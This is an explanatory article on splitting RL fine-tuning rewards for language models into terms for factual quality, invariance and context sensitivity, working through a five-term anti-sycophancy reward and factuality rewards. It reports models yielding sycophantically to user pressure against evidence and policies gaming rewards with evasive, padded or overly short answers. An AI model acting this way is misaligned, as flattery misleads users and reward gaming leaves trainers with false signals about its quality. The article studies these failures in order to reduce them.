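# Reward decomposition in the RL fine-tuning of language models: separate terms for factual quality, invariance and context sensitivity

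## Why a reward is split into terms

In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, a language model writes answers, a scoring procedure assigns each answer a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward decomposition means computing that number from several separately measured parts, called reward terms. Each term targets one property of the answer. For example, one term might check whether the claims are true, and another whether the answer stays the same when the user claims to be an expert. Developers split the reward this way because a single overall score can be the same for a good answer and a bad one that resembles it.

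### Fine-tuning with a reward

RL researchers call the model being trained the policy. It is a probability distribution over answers, $\pi(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is one possible answer. In each training step, the algorithm takes new prompts, samples one or more answers (completions) from the policy, scores them, and changes the model's parameters to make some answers more probable and others less probable.

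For a maths problem, a short program can do the scoring by comparing the final answer with the known one. Most questions allow no such check, and there developers usually turn to a reward model. Human annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developers train a second model to predict those choices. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, use the standard form, in which the reward model gives each answer a number $R$ and the probability that an annotator prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is

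$$\sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If a reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that an annotator will prefer either one, and a response that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Training a policy on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The single score can reflect anything that influenced the annotators, including a preference for responses that agree with them.

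A policy that chases reward alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Most recipes therefore charge it for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before the RL stage. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the resulting objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

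The second part is the KL penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution has moved from another and is zero when they coincide. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the problem's exact solution, in which each answer's probability under the reference model is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results are rescaled to sum to one. If one answer earns $\beta$ more reward than another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of about 2.7. So $\beta$ controls how far the policy moves, and the reward alone determines the direction. If the reward favours flattery, a stronger KL penalty only makes the shift towards flattery smaller. The penalty is common, but some work leaves it out, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026).

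### The GRPO advantage

Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, scores each completion against its siblings. The algorithm samples a group of $G$ completions for the same prompt, computes their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives completion $i$ the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose four completions receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.316, so the advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The update makes the first two completions more likely and the last two less likely, with the strongest effect on the first and last. Clipping removes the incentive to change any token's probability too much in one update. *DeepSeekMath* adds the KL penalty to the loss, outside this calculation, rather than to the reward.

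Now suppose all four earn 0.6. Every numerator is zero, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. The denominator is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. The same thing happens whether the four answers are all excellent or all terrible, as long as their rewards are equal, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group.

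Because of the division, rewards of 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48 produce exactly the same four advantages as the first example, although the answers barely differ in score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias that gives larger advantages to prompts whose completions score nearly alike. Small differences in the reward therefore matter a good deal, even when they come from noise in the scoring.

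### One answer with two explanations

Suppose an economics professor tells a model that a universal basic income would certainly reduce poverty, and asks whether governments should introduce one. The prompt also contains a passage about Finland's 2017–2018 pilot, whose recipients reported higher wellbeing and worked as much as the control group. The model answers yes, which is reasonable given this prompt. But the passage and the professor's opinion both support a yes, so the answer doesn't show which of them the model followed. Scoring the answer doesn't show it either, because a model that relied on the passage and a model that deferred to the professor would get the same score for the same text.

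The way to find out is to change one thing at a time. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, built training data on this plan, and basic income is their own worked example. They paired the Finnish passage with an opposing one, which reports a 10–15% fall in labour supply and a cost of $3 trillion a year. They then crossed the two passages with three grades of pressure, meaning a social cue that carries no evidence. Together with the versions without pressure, each question yields eight prompts:

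| | Passage for basic income | Passage against basic income |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure | Supports it | Opposes it |
| A student "feels" it would work | Supports it | Opposes it |
| An economist believes it would work | Supports it | Opposes it |
| A Nobel laureate is certain of it | Supports it | Opposes it |

Each cell shows the answer a well-behaved model should reach. The answer should stay the same down a column, where only the user's standing changes, but differ across a row, where the evidence changes. The user argues for basic income in all six pressured prompts, so the right-hand column, where the passage disagrees with the user, is the most informative. There, an untrained model told the laureate "you are absolutely right" and ignored the passage.

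Mohsin and colleagues stipulate that a user who supplies pharmacokinetic reasoning gives evidence, while one who says "as a doctor, you should agree with me" only applies pressure. One could object that an expert's opinion, such as an economist's on welfare policy, is itself some evidence. The stipulation is easier to accept when the prompt already contains a passage with the relevant findings, as their prompts always do.

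The right-hand column shows sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards what the user seems to believe or want, regardless of the evidence. Ordinary reward models can make it worse. Shapira and colleagues prove that if, among the reference model's own answers, those endorsing a user's false belief score higher on average than those correcting it, even light optimisation makes endorsement more common. They attribute this gap to annotators who favour agreement, and such gaps were common in their experiments. Wang and colleagues describe a more general underlying problem, which is that a scalar reward compresses many goals into one value, so quite different behaviours can get the same score.

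Splitting the reward changes the information that goes into it, although GRPO still receives a single total per completion, the sum of the terms. This matters particularly for the grid, where answers should be the same down a column and different across a row. These are relations between answers to different prompts, but GRPO compares only completions of the same prompt. A reward term therefore has to bring in the missing answer from outside the group, for example by comparing each completion with a baseline answer, the one the model gave to the same question and passage without pressure.

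### Three properties and how they come apart

Factual quality is the extent to which the claims in an answer are true, as judged by a reference answer, a checker or retrieved sources. Invariance means giving the same substantive answer when an irrelevant part of the prompt changes. Context sensitivity means changing the answer in the right direction when relevant evidence changes.

Mohsin and colleagues define the last two formally, under the names pressure independence and evidence responsiveness. Let $Q$ be the question, $C$ and $C'$ the two opposing passages, and $P_j$ the pressure at level $j$, where level 0 means none. The policy's distribution over answers to such a prompt is $\pi(\cdot \mid P_j, C, Q)$, or $\pi_j^{C}$ for short. A policy is pressure-independent if, for every $j > 0$,

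$$\pi_j^{C} = \pi_0^{C},$$

and evidence-responsive if, for every $j$,

$$\pi_j^{C} \neq \pi_j^{C'}.$$

Taken literally, the first condition is too strict for any real model because a small change in word choice would violate it. The second is too easy because the same small change would satisfy it. Mohsin and colleagues therefore measure the semantic distance between answers and set two thresholds. The answer may move only a little under pressure, and it must move by at least a set amount when the passage is swapped.

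The second gap is that the inequality requires a difference but doesn't specify its direction, so a model that argued against whichever passage it received would satisfy it. Full context sensitivity requires the right direction too. Their definition of sycophancy is also broader than usual, because a policy counts as sycophantic if it breaks either condition. This includes a model that ignores every passage and every user, which few people would call sycophantic.

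None of the three properties guarantees another. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested models in two turns. The model answers, and then the user either objects without new information or supplies a reference note. On the fact-checking dataset EX-FEVER, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B showed context sensitivity but almost no invariance. It corrected 79.9% of its wrong answers when it received the note, but it also abandoned 91.2% of its correct answers when the user only objected.

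Ma and colleagues then trained the same model to hold firm, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Yielding to pressure fell by 32.9 percentage points, but correction in response to evidence fell by more, 53.7 points when the evidence was a neutral note and 48.9 when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure entities, the same kind of training cut yielding by 41.9 points and improved correction by about 10. But correction fell often enough across models and datasets to count as a standing risk, and *Resist and Update* (2026) likewise reports that training only for resistance reduces responsiveness to evidence.

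Invariance can also coexist with poor factual quality. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes a small model, SmolLM3-3B, trained on just one of three available reward terms. Under one of two test prompts its sycophancy score improved by 0.24 while its accuracy dropped by 0.25. The explanation is simple: a model that gives the same answer in both conditions never flips, whether or not the answer is right. (Under the other prompt the same model became more sycophantic and less accurate, so this reward was no bargain anyway.)

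A model can be factually accurate without being invariant. When asked the basic-income question, it could describe the Finnish results to the laureate and the labour-supply results to everyone else. Every sentence would report its source correctly, but the answer would still depend on who was asking. Similarly, a model that faithfully repeats a passage full of errors is context-sensitive but factually wrong.

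### Comparing two answers by machine

To reward invariance or context sensitivity, a program has to decide whether two free-text answers say the same thing. Word overlap is a poor guide, because "should" and "should not" differ by one word. A common tool is a natural language inference (NLI) classifier. It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns three probabilities: that the premise entails the hypothesis (if the first is true, the second must be), that it contradicts it, and that it does neither, which counts as neutral. The three are exhaustive, so

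$$p_{\mathrm{entail}} + p_{\mathrm{contra}} + p_{\mathrm{neutral}} = 1.$$

For the two unpressured answers about basic income, one in favour and one against, the classifier that Mohsin and colleagues used gave a contradiction score of 0.981. A sentence about gift cards for travellers ought to come out as neutral towards both. (One of the untrained model's answers to the basic-income question really did open with gift cards.)

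The entailment, contradiction and neutrality scores sum to one, so a low contradiction score does not show how the rest of the probability is divided between the other two. An answer with scores of 0.90 for entailment, 0.02 for contradiction and 0.08 for neutrality commits to the baseline position, while one with 0.05, 0.02 and 0.93 evades the question. A term that rewards only the absence of contradiction treats them alike. Designing a reward term therefore includes choosing which score to use. NLI also only compares texts with each other, so a completion that repeats a false baseline answer will still get a high entailment score.

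### A short history of split rewards

Two papers from 2023 established the main patterns, though neither dealt with sycophancy. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) observed that annotators struggle to rank long answers with several kinds of error, so they asked annotators to mark the errors instead. They then trained three reward models: one for the relevance of each sub-sentence, one for the factuality of each sentence, and one for the completeness of the whole answer. They weighted these rewards 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 in the total and subtracted a KL penalty at every token.

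The narrower targets were easier to learn. The completeness model agreed with human labels on 70.9% of pairwise comparisons, while a conventional model of overall preference agreed on 57.2%. Human evaluators found fewer factual errors after training with the three rewards than with the single one. The advantage in overall quality was modest. Evaluators preferred the three-reward answers in 30.5% of cases and the single-reward answers in 24.5%, and the rest were ties.

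Wu and colleagues found stronger evidence by removing one reward model at a time. Without the relevance reward, average answer length rose from about 102 to 179 because the policy copied large parts of the source passages. Without the factuality reward, answers became short and direct, and many were made up. Each term had limited a fault that the other two failed to penalize or even encouraged.

Safe RLHF, by Dai and colleagues, had annotators rank helpfulness and harmlessness independently. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and the more complete answer is more helpful but less harmless than a refusal. An annotator who must pick a single winner has to trade the two off privately. With separate rankings, agreement between annotators was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, compared with 61.65% for a single overall preference.

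They used the two sets of rankings to train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. They then trained the policy to maximise average reward while keeping average cost within a limit, using a penalty weight that was adjusted automatically during training. Over three rounds, the share of harmful responses on their evaluation set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, partly because of new adversarial prompts they added during the process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) later objected that the method does not formally guarantee that the finished model respects the limit.

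In both systems, every term scores one answer to one prompt. That works for factuality or harm, but the faults in the columns and rows of the basic-income grid are visible only when two answers are compared. Mohsin and colleagues extended reward decomposition to such comparisons with a five-term reward, which they present as the first use of the method against sycophancy.

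## A five-term reward against sycophancy, taken apart

Each of the five terms in Mohsin and colleagues' reward compares a completion with a text produced before the RL stage, either the opinion the user asserts or the baseline answer. The reward can therefore only be as good as the dataset that supplies these texts, and that dataset has some odd features.

### From one topic to six prompts

Mohsin and colleagues give a language model a category, such as political opinion, and ask for a topic with two opposing positions and real-world evidence for each. The model returns a question, an opinion $o$, the opposite opinion and a passage supporting each side. For basic income, $o$ is that it "would significantly reduce poverty and provide essential economic security". The passage supporting $o$, called the original context, describes the Finnish pilot and a Stanford finding that a stipend of 500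 dollars a month did not reduce employment. The opposite context is the passage about labour supply and cost.

They built 800 of these question groups in four domains, mixing factual questions with matters of opinion. Each group has six pressured prompts, one for each combination of three pressure levels and two passages, which makes 4,800 in total. The user asserts $o$ in each pressured prompt.

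The pressure levels differ in more than the user's credentials. The student only "feels" that basic income would work, while the laureate claims "absolute certainty" and adds "Surely you agree?" If a model gives in to the laureate more often, the cause could be the title, the confident tone or the leading question, and the levels can't show which. This doesn't matter much for training, since the right answer is the same at every level.

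Because the user always asserts $o$, following the passage and giving in to the user lead to the same answer on every original-context prompt. CoPE-Bench, the benchmark in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026), avoids this overlap. It starts from a neutral question that the model answers correctly and adds user pressure, a conflicting passage, or both. When both are present, the model's neutral answer, the user's answer and the passage's answer all differ, which separates stubbornness (repeating the neutral answer) from sycophancy (repeating the user's answer).

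Mohsin and colleagues have only two positions per question, so even their opposite-context prompts leave some doubt about whether a model used the passage. A model that already opposed basic income would answer correctly when the passage argues against it, even if it ignored the passage. CoPE-Bench separates use of the passage from the model's prior answer more cleanly, but its evidence is artificial because its conflicting passages are counterfactual by construction.

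### Baseline answers and the contradiction gate

For each of the two passages, the reference model answers the question once without pressure. A system prompt tells it to state a position in the first sentence, use the passage as its primary evidence, and stop after two or three sentences. These two answers are the baselines for all six pressured prompts in the group.

An NLI classifier then compares the two baselines, and Mohsin and colleagues keep the group only if the contradiction score is at least 0.40, a threshold they chose by judgement. If a pair scores lower, they regenerate it, and after five failed attempts they discard the group. The 800 accepted groups averaged 0.957, so few of the accepted pairs can have been close to the threshold.

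The gate matters because no term in the reward compares answers to the two passages. Each completion is compared only with the baseline for its own passage. If both baselines took the same position, a policy could match them both while ignoring the evidence. Because they contradict each other, a policy that matches the right baseline on every prompt has to change its answer when the passage changes. A reward computed on single prompts can therefore still teach context sensitivity.

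But the gate also removes some of the most useful questions. A group fails when the reference model gives much the same answer to both passages even without pressure from a user. On those questions the model is ignoring the evidence, which is one of the two failures Mohsin and colleagues set out to fix. The remaining groups can teach a model to keep responding to evidence under pressure where it already did so without pressure, but they are much less useful for teaching it to respond to evidence it had been ignoring.

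The classifier makes mistakes too. Hugging Face's *Cross-Encoder for Natural Language Inference*, the model card for the classifier behind the gate, gives its accuracy as 92.38% on SNLI and 90.04% on MultiNLI, the two datasets of sentence pairs on which its developers trained it. The card's example pairs "A man is eating pizza" with "A man eats something". Short arguments about fiscal policy are quite different from that, so the error rate here is probably higher than 8–10%. A wrong score at the gate loses one question group, but the reward terms also use NLI scores, and errors in those directly affect the advantage.

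The approach works only if a developer can remove the pressure from the prompt. That is easy in this dataset, because the pressure is a preamble placed before the question. *Resist and Update* relies on a similar pressure-free reference, but uses it to adjust the model's internal activations while the model answers. The paper warns that such a reference is harder to construct when the same words carry both pressure and evidence. For example, if a doctor cites a clinical trial while appealing to their own authority, it's not obvious what the baseline prompt should keep.

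### Warm-up, then GRPO

Mohsin and colleagues first use supervised fine-tuning to train the model to reproduce the pressure-free baseline answers. They then run GRPO with four completions per prompt and score each with the five-term reward.

Some kind of warm-up makes sense because GRPO can only reinforce answers that the policy produces. In the basic-income example, the untrained model failed on all three opposite-context prompts, and a group of four such failures contains no right answer to reinforce.

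After an early run collapsed into very short answers, Mohsin and colleagues added a multiplier that sets the reward to zero for any completion under 60 words. But the two baselines for basic income, as printed, are only 44 and 43 words long. A completion that repeated either one word for word would agree with it perfectly and get no reward, so the policy has to learn to say the same thing at greater length. The warm-up, meanwhile, trains the policy on texts too short to get a reward in the next phase.

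The description also doesn't make entirely clear what counts as a group. One illustration standardises the rewards of six replies to the six prompts in a question group, whereas GRPO standardises across completions of the same prompt. The difference matters because some prompts have a higher maximum reward than others. The arithmetic below uses four completions of one prompt.

### The five terms and their weighted sums

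Let $y$ be the completion and $b$ the baseline answer for the same question and passage. Let $h$ be 1 if $y$ contains hedging language, such as "both positions have validity", and 0 otherwise. The terms are as follows.

| Term | Formula | Applies to | Failure it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance, $R_p$ | $1 - p_{\mathrm{contra}}(b,y)$ | All prompts | Abandoning the baseline position under pressure |
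| Context fidelity, $R_c$ | $p_{\mathrm{entail}}(b,y)$ | All prompts | Ignoring the passage |
| Position consistency, $R_{\mathrm{pos}}$ | $p_{\mathrm{entail}}(b,y) - p_{\mathrm{contra}}(b,y)$ | Opposite context only | Siding with the user against the passage |
| Agreement suppression, $R_g$ | $h + p_{\mathrm{entail}}(o,y)$ | All prompts, as a penalty | Hedging, or endorsing the user's opinion by default |
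| Factual correctness, $R_q$ | $p_{\mathrm{entail}}(b,y)$ | Factual questions only | Getting the facts wrong |

The untrained model's replies show why one term would not be enough. When it told the laureate "you are absolutely right" despite the opposing passage, it contradicted the baseline, so $R_p$ is low and $R_{\mathrm{pos}}$ is negative. Its reply to the economist conceded that fiscal concerns were real and called the evidence mixed, which might not register as a contradiction, but the hedge flag in $R_g$ catches it. A completion entirely about gift cards would score nearly full marks on $R_p$ but almost nothing on $R_c$.

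Of the five terms' names, that of $R_q$ is the most ambitious and the least justified, because the term uses only the model's own earlier answer to the same passage, with no reference answer or outside source.

For factual questions, the total reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{fact}} = w_p R_p + w_c R_c + w_q R_q + w_{\mathrm{pos}} R_{\mathrm{pos}} - w_g R_g,$$

and for subjective questions it is

$$R_{\mathrm{subj}} = (w_p + w_q) R_p + w_c R_c + w_{\mathrm{pos}} R_{\mathrm{pos}} - w_g R_g.$$

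The length multiplier then applies to the total. The reward omits $R_{\mathrm{pos}}$ on original-context prompts. Subjective questions have no factual term, so the factual weight goes to pressure resistance, $R_p$. This choice is debatable because $R_p$ is the easiest term for an evasive answer to satisfy.

The direction of the entailment test also matters. Mohsin and colleagues describe a matching evaluation score as testing whether the response entails the baseline, but their formula lists the baseline first, where the premise usually goes. If the baseline is the premise, a completion that adds a new fact is strictly neutral, because the baseline doesn't guarantee that fact, whereas additions do no harm if the completion is the premise. Baselines are about 45 words long and rewarded completions must have at least 60, so every rewarded completion has to add something, and a strict classifier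 would treat the two directions quite differently.

### Five terms, four measurements

Mohsin and colleagues present the five terms as separate signals. Substituting the formulas into each other, a step that goes beyond their paper, shows how much the terms share. Write

$$e = p_{\mathrm{entail}}(b,y), \qquad c = p_{\mathrm{contra}}(b,y), \qquad a = p_{\mathrm{entail}}(o,y).$$

Then $R_p = 1 - c$ and $R_c = R_q = e$. On opposite-context prompts,

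$$R_{\mathrm{pos}} = e - c = R_p + R_c - 1.$$

So position consistency is pressure resistance plus context fidelity, minus a constant, and factual correctness is context fidelity under another name. The five terms reweight four measurements: $e$, $c$, $h$ and $a$. For a factual question with an opposite context, collecting them gives

$$R = w_p + (w_c + w_q + w_{\mathrm{pos}})\,e - (w_p + w_{\mathrm{pos}})\,c - w_g (h + a).$$

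Mohsin and colleagues leave the weights as symbols in their formulas. Setting them all to 1 for illustration makes the four kinds of prompt easy to compare.

| Question | Passage contradicts the user | Passage supports the user |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | $1 + 3e - 2c - h - a$ | $1 + 2e - c - h - a$ |
| Subjective | $2 + 2e - 3c - h - a$ | $2 + e - 2c - h - a$ |

GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so the constants and any factor common to the whole reward cancel, and only the proportions between the coefficients affect the advantages. On a factual question with an opposite context, $R_{\mathrm{pos}}$ changes the proportions of $e$, $c$ and $h + a$ from 2:1:1 to 3:2:1. This makes the agreement penalty relatively weaker on the prompts where the user and the passage disagree. The weaker penalty probably does little damage, since an answer that gives in to the user there also contradicts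 the baseline and loses reward through $c$.

Because these terms overlap, their separate names make the reward look better protected against classifier errors than it is. If the classifier overrates $e$ by 0.1 on a factual question with an opposite context, three terms rise together and the total goes up by 0.3. The reward can still work, and a designer may choose to count entailment three times. But the overlap also means that, on factual questions, removing $R_c$ and removing $R_q$ would change the reward in the same way if their weights were equal. The different effects in the paper's ablations must therefore come from unequal weights, the subjective questions or chance.

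### When the passage contradicts the user

In this example, the passage contradicts the user on a factual question, such as whether hot water always freezes faster than cold. The policy produces four completions with the made-up but plausible scores below, and all the weights are 1.

| Completion | $e$ | $c$ | $h$ | $a$ | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the passage | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.02 | 3.62 | +1.51 |
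| Gives in to the user | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | −1.64 | −1.25 |
| Hedges | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.39 |
| Says nothing relevant | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | +0.13 |

The reward works well for its main purpose. The completion that follows the passage scores more than 5 points higher than the one that gives in, and the update strongly favors following the passage.

The completion that says nothing relevant also gets a small positive advantage, so training makes it slightly more likely. Its reward of 1.00 consists almost entirely of the constant in $R_p$, but all four completions receive that constant, so it doesn't explain the advantage. The completion scores above the group's mean of 0.745 because it avoids both contradiction and agreement, while the other two bad completions pull the mean down.

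How much this matters depends on the rest of the group. If a second completion that follows the passage replaces the one that gives in, the empty answer's advantage falls to −0.66. If instead a second completion that gives in replaces the good one, the empty answer becomes the best of the four, with an advantage of +1.39. The second case is worrying because a model that usually gives in will often produce such groups. A warm-up that makes good answers common before GRPO starts would reduce the problem.

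The length floor produces a similar anomaly. A completion under 60 words scores zero, the same as the hedge and 1.64 points more than the completion that gives in.

### When the passage supports the user

The design has a more basic conflict on original-context prompts. The evidence in these prompts supports $o$, so a good answer will often entail $o$. But $R_g$, as printed, subtracts that entailment on every prompt. The same sentence therefore earns a reward for matching the baseline and a penalty for agreeing with the user.

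In this example, the right answer on such a prompt scores $(e, c, h, a) = (0.90, 0.03, 0, 0.90)$, and the irrelevant answer and the equal weights are the same as in the previous example. The table shows the right answer's reward first and the irrelevant answer's second.

| Question | Passage contradicts the user | Passage supports the user |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 3.62 against 1.00 | 1.87 against 1.00 |
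| Subjective | 3.69 against 1.90 | 1.94 against 1.90 |

In the bottom-right cell, the right answer scores highest, but only by 0.04 over the irrelevant answer. Its entailment is 0.85 higher with both the baseline and the user's opinion, but the reward adds one and subtracts the other, so they cancel. This leaves only a difference of 0.02 in contradiction, counted twice.

For general weights, the margin in that cell is

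$$0.02\,(w_p + w_q) + 0.85\,(w_c - w_g).$$

The outcome depends mainly on whether context fidelity outweighs the agreement penalty. If $w_p$ and $w_q$ are both 1, the irrelevant answer gets the higher reward once $w_g$ exceeds $w_c$ by about 0.05. If $w_c$ is much larger than $w_g$, the conflict is mild. So the formulas alone don't establish that the conflict harmed the trained models.

GRPO magnifies small reward differences within a group, so a margin of 0.04 is fragile. If the classifier's entailment scores are off by a few hundredths, the irrelevant answers can get the higher reward, and the update then reinforces them as strongly as it would have reinforced the right ones.

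Mohsin and colleagues may have implemented $R_g$ differently from the printed formula. When they illustrate how the reward treats the untrained replies, they rate the agreement penalty as low for the reply to the laureate prompt with the Finnish passage. That reply opens by repeating the first half of $o$ almost word for word, so the printed formula should give it a high penalty. The low rating would make sense if their code applied the entailment part only when the passage opposes $o$.

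The penalty is sometimes right on these prompts, though. In the basic-income example, the user says that the policy would reduce poverty, while the Finnish passage covers wellbeing, stress and employment but doesn't mention poverty. A careful answer could use the passage to support the policy without endorsing the user's stronger claim. It would then score well on $e$ but only moderately on $a$. Two of the untrained model's three replies to the Finnish passage repeat the claim about poverty. Mohsin and colleagues label the reply to the laureate correct and the reply to the economist only partly correct. A penalty on $a$ would discourage the model from repeating the user's claim in this way.

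$R_g$ is meant to penalise agreement that would occur whatever the evidence, but the score for a single completion can't show what the model would have said with the other passage. One repair would be to measure how strongly the baseline entails $o$ and penalise only entailment beyond that level. The model would then lose reward only for agreeing with the user more than the evidence had already led it to.

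### Passages the model should not follow

Every term except $R_g$ treats the baseline as the right answer, and the baseline follows the passage in the prompt. That is reasonable enough for opinions. But if the two baselines in a group contradict each other on a factual question, at most one is true, yet $R_q$ gives the same reward for matching either. The factual-correctness term may therefore reward a false answer in one column of the grid. Mohsin and colleagues could reply that the model is only reporting what the passage supports, but the reward already has a separate term for context fidelity.

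Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, object more broadly to training that rewards only resisting pressure and updating on evidence, and they discuss Mohsin and colleagues' work in that context. They argue that a model should also reject unreliable sources, and that such training can't teach this if neither the reward nor the preference labels depend on a source's reliability. The model learns how readily to defer, and it defers to reliable and unreliable sources alike.

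They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In each case, a source contradicted the model's answer to a question with two possible answers and stated its own reliability. As they raised the weight on updating from 0 to 2, the share of cases in which the model accepted a reliable source rose from 0.00 to 0.97, but the share in which it rejected a source no better than chance fell from 0.85 to 0.00. Before training, the shares were 0.67 and 0.52, and no weight they tried did as well on both.

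Changing the training data helped. Yang and Yeung built examples in which the model should switch answers only if the source's stated reliability is higher than the model's initial confidence in its own answer. After training on these examples, the model made the right decision 84% of the time, up from 64%. When the source was a senior expert with an audited accuracy of 50%, it kept its answer in 85% of cases, up from 44%. But it relied on the figure in the source's own testimony rather than on a separate track record, so a source that overstated its reliability could presumably still mislead it.

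This evidence is only indirectly relevant to the five-term reward. Yang and Yeung used a different training method, and their sources were witnesses in a constructed puzzle, while Mohsin and colleagues used passages of text. A baseline answer could also, in principle, reflect how reliable a source is. If the prompt mentioned that a passage came from a discredited study, a sensible reference model would discount the passage, and the reward would favour completions that did the same.

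The data pipeline works against this. The system prompt for the baselines tells the model to use the passage as its primary evidence. If the model still discounted a bad passage, its two baselines would probably agree, so the pair would fail the contradiction gate and the question would never reach training. A reward built this way can teach a model to follow its passage under pressure, but rewarding true answers would require a source of truth besides the passage and the model's earlier reading of it.

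## Measuring and rewarding factual quality

The simplest external standard for correctness is a reference answer written before training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used reference answers for HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, and counted a completion as correct only if its final answer matched the reference exactly. This check takes almost no compute, but it needs a reference for every question and rejects correct answers that are worded differently. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead had a language model judge correctness, which takes more compute but allows for rewording.

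When an answer runs to several paragraphs, no single reference can cover every good version, but a program can split the completion into separate claims and look each one up. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) did this with VeriScore. A language model extracts the checkable claims, a Google search collects evidence, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports each claim. VeriScore originally took about two minutes per response, which is far too slow when every training step produces new completions. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, with 32 H100 GPUs serving the checker alone. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) moves some of the work out of the training loop by preparing a checklist of facts for each question in advance, but the checklist can't be used to check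 claims it doesn't cover.

A developer without references or a search tool can use agreement among the policy's own samples instead. One such method, test-time reinforcement learning, treats the most common answer in a group as correct. If 40 of 64 completions name Sydney as the capital of Australia, those 40 get the reward, even though the capital is Canberra. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* cites a warning that this kind of polling does not consistently improve accuracy and can amplify shared misconceptions.

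$R_q$, the factual term in the five-term reward, is based on even less information, a single baseline answer that can be wrong. Mohsin and colleagues call this answer an anchor, not a truth label.

### Precision, detail and relevance in long answers

Suppose the checker finds $T$ claims in an answer and evidence for $F$ of them. Rewarding precision, $F/T$, alone encourages a policy to stop early, because each further claim is likely to be less certain than the ones before it. A policy asked for a biography can score a perfect 1 by stating only the claim most likely to be correct. An answer with 50 claims and 10 errors scores 0.8, though most readers would learn far more from it.

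Rewarding the number of supported claims creates a different problem, because a model can increase its reward by adding correct but irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work. Nearly all of the rest of its precise, detailed answer consisted of correct facts about immigration law that did not help answer the question.

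Their reward therefore has three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\,y \succ y_{\mathrm{ref}}\,].$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer without claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The second term rewards detail, with a logarithm so that each extra fact adds less than the one before. The third term adds $\mu$ if a language model judge prefers the answer to one that the starting model wrote to the same question. A completion in the wrong format gets −1 instead of the sum.

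The weight $\lambda$ determines how the first two terms trade off. An answer with 10 claims, all supported, has a precision term of 0.91 and a logarithm of 2.40. An answer with 50 claims, 40 of them supported, has a precision term of 0.78 and a logarithm of 3.71. If the judge rates the two answers equally, the longer one gets the higher reward only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.095. Chen and colleagues tried 0.01 and 0.1, which are below and above this threshold.

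The results are averages over six benchmarks of long factual answers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with GRPO. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward terms | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
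| Precision, detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Oddly, training on precision alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0 rather than causing a collapse into short answers. The 1 in the denominator may have helped, because it makes the precision term reward length slightly. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 0.5 and an answer with nine scores 0.9. However, Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which optimising precision shortened answers, and their own supervised warm-up cut supported claims by a quarter.

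The Leon Wildes problem did appear. Rewarding precision and detail together gave the highest precision in the table but the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found that the model had padded them with general statements that were true but not very relevant. A developer who tracked only the factual scores would have picked this model as the best.

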